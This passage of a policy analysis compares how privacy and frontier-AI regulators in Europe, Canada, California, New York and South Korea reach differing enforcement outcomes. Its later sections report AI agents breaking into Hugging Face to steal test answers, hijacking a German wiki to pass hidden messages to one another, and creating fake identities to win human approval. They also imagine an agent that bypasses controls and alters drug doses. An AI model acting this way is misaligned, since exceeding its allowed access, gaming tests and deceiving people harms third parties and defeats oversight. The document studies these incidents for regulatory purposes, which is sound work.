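The study has limits as a guide to enforcement. Its sample is mostly European and mixes detailed official documents with a blog post from Bavaria. It also predates the Cologne judgment and the Canadian report on ChatGPT. The EDPB affirmed a critical role for consent in the texts studied, but in its 2026 guidelines it considers consent unlikely to be available for scraping. The French authority has also since issued advice on legitimate interests. Kirk and Stephenson (2025), in *CNIL Clarifies GDPR Basis for AI Training*, welcome that advice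 but warn companies not to assume that GDPR compliance at the training stage is solved.

### Why regulators interpret one law differently

The GDPR's test for legitimate interests leaves a lot to judgement. In *Submission to the European Data Protection Board’s Public Consultation*, Li, Li and colleagues describe its necessity and balancing steps as "inherently fluid". They found that some national authorities insist on transparency and strict limits on data collection, while others are more flexible, especially when AI training serves innovation and economic growth.

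Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, attributes the different conclusions to the way the EU organises data protection rather than to the text of the GDPR. She counts 46 potentially different opinions among data protection authorities: 27 from the member states, 16 from the German states, and three from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Most of these authorities never give an opinion on a particular company, so the count is a better guide to the potential for disagreement than to how often it happens.

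Arnal also cites a 2024 report by the European Commission, in which companies and other market participants described conflicts outside AI. For example, authorities in three member states disagreed on the appropriate legal basis for using personal data in clinical trials. Some authorities reportedly did not follow EDPB guidelines. These complaints suggest the problem is not specific to generative AI, although companies have an interest in portraying regulators as inconsistent.

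Arnal's main example is Meta. She writes that Britain "swiftly determined" that Meta could train on public posts on the basis of legitimate interests, while the EU took months under broadly the same law. This overstates the British decision, because the British regulator, the ICO, said it had not approved the training. The process was faster in Britain, where Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead. It began training on European users' posts in May 2025. Having one national regulator probably helped Britain move faster, but the example does not show that the British and Irish regulators disagreed about whether the training was lawful.

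Resources might also affect what regulators do. Li and colleagues suggest that the EDPB's heavy workload may have discouraged it from writing detailed guidance on AI training. A national authority with few technical staff might likewise prefer a company's promises to a long investigation. But a general inability to impose fines cannot explain why Ireland negotiated with Meta. According to Arnal, the Irish authority imposed 87 per cent of GDPR fines across the EU in 2023, most of them against Meta. That share reflects both the authority's strictness and the number of large technology companies with their European base in Dublin.

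The effect of political pressure is harder to establish. The GDPR requires authorities to be independent, but they still work in countries whose governments want AI investment. The Cross-Border Data Forum article asks whether the current political enthusiasm for deregulation has influenced Europe's privacy authorities, but leaves the question open. It also mentions procedural constraints and the difficulty of applying older rules to AI.

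To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare similar cases handled by authorities with different budgets or degrees of independence. The one-stop-shop makes this difficult because it assigns many of the largest companies to the Irish authority.

### Court review

Courts have sometimes created differences that did not exist when the regulators decided. British Columbia and Alberta both ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of residents' faces, under nearly identical rules on publicly available information. Clearview then made a constitutional argument in the Alberta court that it did not make in the same form in British Columbia. The Alberta court struck out the words that gave magazines, books and newspapers as examples of publications, while British Columbia's rule did not change.

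An appeal in Alberta was pending in May 2026. The four Canadian authorities wrote that the Clearview cases would not change their conclusion that much of OpenAI's training data falls outside the exception. They have a good argument in Alberta, because the court there left in place a separate requirement that it be reasonable to assume the person concerned provided the information.

The courts in Rome and London mainly considered whether the regulator had jurisdiction. Their rulings affect which decisions remain in force but cannot explain why regulators chose different remedies. Canada's four authorities disagreed about ChatGPT although no court had reviewed their report.

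A regulator may also accept a company's promises to avoid a long court case. Canada's federal office, for example, would have had to go to court to force OpenAI to change anything. Court review could therefore influence many more cases than those that end in a judgment, but regulators rarely say how much the risk of litigation affected a settlement.

A court with authority over several countries can also settle a disagreement between regulators. European authorities were long uncertain whether a purely commercial interest could count as a legitimate interest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that it can, which according to Li and colleagues "effectively resolved many disputes". The court has not given a comparable ruling on how much personal data a developer may use to train a model, or on when people should have expected their data to be used this way.

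### How much each explanation accounts for

| Explanation | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the law | British Columbia and Alberta could not accept the consent argument that Canada's federal office accepted | European bodies disagreed under the same GDPR | A great deal between countries or provinces with different consent rules; little within the EEA |
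| Rules on who may act | European authorities sent their files to Ireland, and Italy lost its case | Most had not decided during the 14 months when they were competent | Much of why European cases moved or failed; nothing about whether OpenAI broke the law |
| Period and model examined | Canada's federal office treated older and newer OpenAI models differently | Italy and South Korea responded differently to the same leak | A moderate amount, and some apparent contradictions disappear |
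| Remedies available | Britain could add a fine to its order against Clearview | Three Canadian provinces used their order powers against Clearview but not OpenAI | The range of possible remedies, but not which one a regulator chooses |
| Interpretation and bargaining | Hamburg and the Cologne court chose different dates for users' expectations; OpenAI negotiated a result that X and xAI did not | British Columbia and Alberta said their statutes left them no room to follow the federal office | Probably the most where the law is the same, especially for remedies |
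| Court review | Alberta and British Columbia courts treated similar rules differently | The Canadian authorities disagreed about ChatGPT before any court was involved | Which decisions survive; its effect on settlements is unknown |

The wording of British Columbia's law explains why its commissioner could not accept OpenAI's safeguards as a substitute for consent. The law did not force him to choose recommendations over an order, and he made that choice after OpenAI had promised changes. Interpretation and bargaining better explain that choice.

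### Few cases and missing decisions

This ranking is tentative because it is based on a handful of companies, and three of the five main comparisons involve OpenAI. Each comparison also involved more than one difference. Britain and Australia, for example, had different privacy laws as well as different powers, so the Clearview case does not isolate the effect of either.

The decisions are not fully independent. The Canadian authorities cited the EDPB's opinion on AI models when they recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from social media and discussion forums. Hamburg cited the Cologne judgment when it dropped its proceedings against Meta. When regulators agree, one may have followed another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately.

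No two privacy authorities in these cases published opposite final findings on the same conduct under the same statute. Regulators may therefore agree more often than their different remedies suggest, but the published decisions probably overrepresent findings against companies, because an authority that sees no breach may close its inquiry without publishing its reasons. The files that European authorities sent to Ireland may also contain conflicting views of ChatGPT that the public has never seen.

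Settlements hide disagreement in a similar way. When the ICO announced changes by ten AI developers, it did not say which had trained their models lawfully. The list of promises might have looked much the same whether the ICO had serious doubts about two of the companies or all ten. Ireland's statement on Meta likewise does not show how close the regulator came to objecting. A published Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch would be unusually useful, because researchers could compare it with Italy's findings on the same conduct under the same law.

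## What this means for enforcing frontier AI rules across borders

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have made a final decision under a law written specifically for frontier AI. These laws deal with the dangers a model poses, such as helping someone build a weapon or breaking into computer systems, whereas the privacy cases dealt with people's data. But several regulators are already investigating the same developers over the same incidents, and they may well reach different conclusions again.

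### The laws and their enforcers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to correct a breach and impose fines, according to 高 (2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Investigators may also question company staff (JURIST, 2026, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out in September when he told developers to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

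Developers of the most capable models, which the act describes as having systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

California's frontier law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and imposes the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days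 of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, another law firm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The main difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours after the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred (Wiley, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire,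 Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general, who will enforce the law, announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with those of California and New York.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and report these measures to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to correct a breach, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

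| Jurisdiction | Main enforcer | When a developer must report a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | Without undue delay | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Attorney general | Within 15 days of discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Attorney general | Within 72 hours of reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
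| South Korea | Science ministry | Under its own incident-response system | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

The United States has no federal frontier AI law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Members of Congress have since proposed several bills. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three later proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

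### One hack, many investigators

In June and July 2026, OpenAI gave AI agents a cybersecurity test inside its own systems. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test (KQED). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests.

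A senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. OpenAI is based in California, and the law had seemed designed for such a case, but its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and dangerous deception by a model outside an evaluation. The hack caused no known injuries, and it began in an evaluation.

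California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He has said he is watching whether AI companies comply with state laws, including those on consumer protection, data security and privacy. He also has a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring that includes security commitments (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No other frontier AI regulator is known to have a comparable agreement with the company, so California's conclusions could rest on duties that do not exist elsewhere.

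A coalition of 15 other states wrote to OpenAI to demand answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). One member, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), then issued its own subpoena on 24 August. The FTC was also reportedly likely to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

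OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the European Commission by 31 July (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the office was investigating the two companies over the hacks. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), but the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing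 the companies' replies.

The European case may fail because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI says that the model chiefly responsible for the hack was an internal one that it never released. This is a serious defence under the act's wording. The Commission could answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that agents attacking another company's servers were operating in such conditions. However, OpenAI never intended to test them there. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would apply the act broadly to what developers do before release.

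Two causes of the differences in the privacy cases are already visible here. The wording of California's law kept the hack out of the state's reporting system, and a dispute over the AI Office's legal authority could keep it out of the EU's. If either regulator decided that its frontier law did not apply, that would not mean OpenAI had tested its agents safely.

### The AI Office and the GDPR's lead authority

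Under the GDPR, any number of national authorities could investigate a foreign developer until it opened an office in the EEA, after which it would deal mainly with one. The AI Act gives the Commission sole power over general-purpose models, wherever the developer has its office. If OpenAI moved from Dublin to Paris, the Commission's AI Office would keep the case, so the move could not create the gap in competence that the Rome judgment exposed.

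Central enforcement also removes the need to reconcile the views of dozens of authorities, and the risk that a company bases itself in the country with the most lenient regulator. A developer gets one set of questions and one decision for the whole EU.

Capacity is another problem. In late July the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office (Fortune, 2026). These staff have to supervise American, Chinese and European developers. Central enforcement can also be slow. The Commission has the main responsibility for very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, and it has not decided the Grok case after more than ten months.

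Unlike the independent privacy authorities, the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes laws, promotes investment and negotiates trade with the United States. If the Commission decided to enforce the rules less strictly against American developers to get a trade agreement, no French or German authority could take over a case about a general-purpose model. Under the GDPR, Hamburg's commissioner could at least threaten to stop Meta's training for three months when he disagreed with the Irish regulator.

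National authorities, rather than the AI Office, will enforce most of the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools. Those rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their contact point. Once the rules apply, a single accident could involve both the AI Office, which oversees the model, and a national regulator, which oversees the product built on it. If the accident exposed personal data, the Irish privacy authority might also have a case.

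A central regulator also has to find out about incidents. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report, but that the Commission would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the report was late.

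### A late report in three jurisdictions

Suppose a San Francisco developer with annual revenue of $20 billion sells an agent that manages orders for hospital pharmacies. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. On 1 March 2027 the agent bypasses the developer's controls and changes the doses on hundreds of orders, and patients in Sacramento, Brooklyn and Antwerp become seriously ill.

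On 4 March the developer's engineers read the logs, shut the agent down and conclude that it probably caused the illnesses. An internal review confirms this on 10 March. The lawyers then spend ten days on the wording, and the developer reports to the AI Office, California and New York on 20 March.

New York's case is the easiest. The engineers had a reasonable belief on 4 March, so the 72-hour deadline passed on 7 March and the report is 13 days late.

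In California, the developer had 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. If it discovered the incident on 4 March, the report was one day late. If discovery means confirmation, the deadline was 25 March and the report was on time. The attorney general and the developer could agree on every fact and still disagree about which date counts as the date of discovery.

The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. Signatories of the code of practice have five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health. If the AI Office treats the agent's actions as a breach of the hospitals' systems, the report is late whichever date the office counts from. If the office treats them as harm to health, it faces the same question as California. Because the code does not replace the Act, the office could also decide that spending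 ten days on wording was undue delay, even if the developer reported within 15 days.

| | If the time starts on 4 March | If it starts on 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 13 days late | Argument unlikely to succeed, because the engineers already had a reasonable belief |
| California, 15 days | One day late | In time |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach, five days | 11 days late | Five days late |
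| EU code, harm to health, 15 days | One day late | In time |

The three regulators could therefore reach different findings without any of them making a mistake. Most of the difference would come from the wording of the laws, as it did between the federal and provincial authorities in Canada. But California and the AI Office could also read similar deadlines differently, just as the Cologne court and Hamburg's commissioner disagreed about users' expectations.

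The remedies could differ much more. New York could impose up to $1 million for a first violation. California could seek the same amount, or several times as much if a court counted more than one violation. The EU could fine the developer up to $600 million, which is 3 per cent of its revenue, and the AI Office could also order changes to the agent or take it off the market. The two state laws provide for penalties but not recalls, though an attorney general could use other laws to ask a court to stop the product.

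These are maximums, and in the privacy cases regulators often preferred a company's promises to a fine. The developer might offer all three regulators a round-the-clock incident team and yearly outside audits. The AI Office might accept this offer, as Ireland's authority accepted Meta's safeguards, while New York might still impose the full $1 million to show that it takes its new deadline seriously. The developer could then pay a fine only in New York, even though its potential fine in Europe was larger.

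New York could also finish first, since it needs little more than the dates, while the AI Office would probably examine the developer's risk assessment as well. The AI Office took until October to send OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents they disclosed in July. By the time it reached a decision on the pharmacy agent, the developer might have replaced the model, and the decision would concern a product nobody uses. If the developer appealed in New York over when it had a "reasonable belief", the other two regulators might wait for the judgment even though it would not bind them.

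The result changes if the agent escaped during an internal test and altered the orders before the developer had released it. The developer would then invoke the AI Act's research exemption, and the AI Office might never consider the question of delay. The patients' injuries would still bring the incident within California's definition, which the Hugging Face hack did not meet. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, so its attorney general would have to show that one of these applied to an unreleased model from San Francisco.

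### Tools for coordination

From April 2027, the GDPR's new procedural regulation will generally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, which an authority can extend by 12 months in complex cases. That should make a case like Meta's less likely to end without a decision. But the regulation covers only privacy authorities, and the AI Office has no comparable deadline for deciding a case. In the pharmacy example, the regulation would help only if patients' data had leaked, and then only with the investigation of the leak.

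California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). The list does not mention foreign regulators. Before sharing a report, the office must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. New York's office has more freedom because it may share reports with other governmental agencies at its discretion.

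*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start this because its AI office belongs to a financial regulator. The proposal would not help the AI Office in Brussels, but the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement protecting it. The EU and individual states could try to negotiate one. Until then, the simplest solution is for the developer to consent to the exchange, since a company that has told all three regulators the same thing loses little by agreeing.

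Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. In 2024, nine governments and the EU began to cooperate through a network of AI safety institutes, with members including Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea. In their first joint exercise, the institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results. This is useful for regulators to know, since such differences could lead them to disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

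The network cannot investigate or fine anyone, and an institute normally needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Tests can also cause incidents. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Britain's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by an Anthropic agent. The agent wrote malicious code and created fake identities to get a human to approve it. The institute found no real-world harm. Regulators in different countries can all start from the institute's count, but each would still have to decide whether such behaviour breaks its own law.

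The Canadian method would suit the pharmacy case, because the main factual question is what the engineers knew on 4 March. One team could interview them once, examine the logs and publish a single chronology. The regulators would still apply three different deadlines and decide separately, but they would rely on the same account of what happened.

An outside evaluator could do some of this work. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, investigated the Hugging Face hack with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of events, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Regulators with legal powers would not have to accept such limits. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's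 office, describes a framework for independent safety assessments that California adopted in September 2026. If other regulators trusted the assessors, several of them could use the same assessment.

**Mutual recognition.** California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain state duties by following federal standards that are at least substantially equivalent (Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*). This could save a developer from writing several versions of the same report. So far there are few federal standards to recognise, and the arrangement does not let developers meet federal duties by following state standards. It also covers only how a company complies, so New York would not have to accept California's conclusion that a report was on time.

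Mutual recognition would require regulators to trust one another's decisions. The EU is unlikely to accept a finding from an American state whose law did not require a report on the Hugging Face hack. A more realistic first step would be a single incident form that the developer sends to every regulator by the shortest applicable deadline, which was New York's 72 hours in the pharmacy case.

### The case for and against uniform enforcement

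Complying with different sets of rules takes developers time and money, even when the rules are nearly the same. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that New York's changes to the Californian model produce "more friction, not more coherence". The pharmacy developer's engineers would have had to prepare for three deadlines in the same week they were trying to find out what their agent had done, which would have left them less time to deal with the danger.

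Conflicting findings also leave the public uncertain. If New York finds that a report was late and California finds nothing wrong, hospitals cannot easily tell whether the developer was careless or just happened to face a stricter regulator. Separate regulators also let companies choose whom to cooperate with. In spring 2026, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic had not yet given it access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Commission could only say that it would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

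However, a gap in a uniform rule exists everywhere the rule applies. SB 53 set its reporting threshold so high that the Hugging Face hack fell outside it, and New York copied much of the definition. If Congress had made California's rule the only one in the country, no US regulator could have used a different frontier law to fill the gap. According to Mission Local, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener has an interest in being proved right, but the episode shows how much can depend on one governor's decision.

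Having several enforcers also helps when one of them doesn't act. When California's emergency office concluded that it had nothing to receive, the attorney general, 15 states and the AI Office could still ask questions. If the only regulator had been weak or understaffed, the main evidence would have been OpenAI's own account and the limited outside investigation the company permitted.

Another argument for letting rules differ is that regulators can compare the results. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence when nobody yet knows which rules work. After a year or two, regulators should be able to compare New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day one. Short deadlines may bring earlier warnings, or hurried reports that are mostly wrong. But regulators can learn from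 this only if they publish enough about the reports they receive. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and New York will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028.

Large developers may also resolve many of the differences themselves. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, because that is simpler than running several systems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus between American states and other countries on published safety frameworks. Following the strictest standard works well for deadlines, since a report that satisfies New York will usually be early enough for California. It does not work for disputes over competence, where the developer's interest is to argue that no law applies.

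On balance, there is a strong case for regulators to work from the same facts but decide separately. A common incident form, shared evidence and comparable tests would remove much of the burden that critics complain about, without making every jurisdiction depend on one regulator. The case for a single decision-maker is stronger within the EU than between countries that have no common court to correct that decision-maker. Within the EU, the GDPR has shown what happens when national authorities can lose a case to one another.

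### How far the privacy cases carry over

Much of the disagreement over ChatGPT concerned consent and legitimate interests, neither of which appears in frontier AI laws. A regulator enforcing those laws asks whether a developer foresaw that its agent might change a dose, and whether it did enough to prevent this. The regulator does not also have to ask whether a woman on a patients' forum expected a company to read her post. On foresight and prevention, the laws of California, New York and the EU are closer to one another than PIPEDA is to British Columbia's privacy statute.

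Regulators still have to rely heavily on judgement, because there is no agreed level of risk at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. There is also no agreed limit on how much personal data may remain in a training set, so privacy authorities concentrated on things they could check. Regulators of frontier AI may do the same, for example by checking whether a company published its framework and when it sent its report.

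Privacy cases usually involve people who know they have been affected and can complain. A flaw in an unreleased model may affect nobody at first and then many people at once, so regulators depend more on developers, whistleblowers and outside researchers. The AI Office has opened a confidential reporting channel for developers' employees, which may prove more valuable than its power to impose fines.

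Delay also does more harm in frontier AI cases than in privacy cases. The Canadian findings on OpenAI's retired models could still guide how the company treats people's data, but a finding that a model was too dangerous to release is much less useful after the accident. The temporary measures in the privacy cases, such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the Irish court application against X, may therefore be better precedents for frontier AI than the fines that came years later. Both led to changes within weeks, before anyone had decided whether the company had broken the law.
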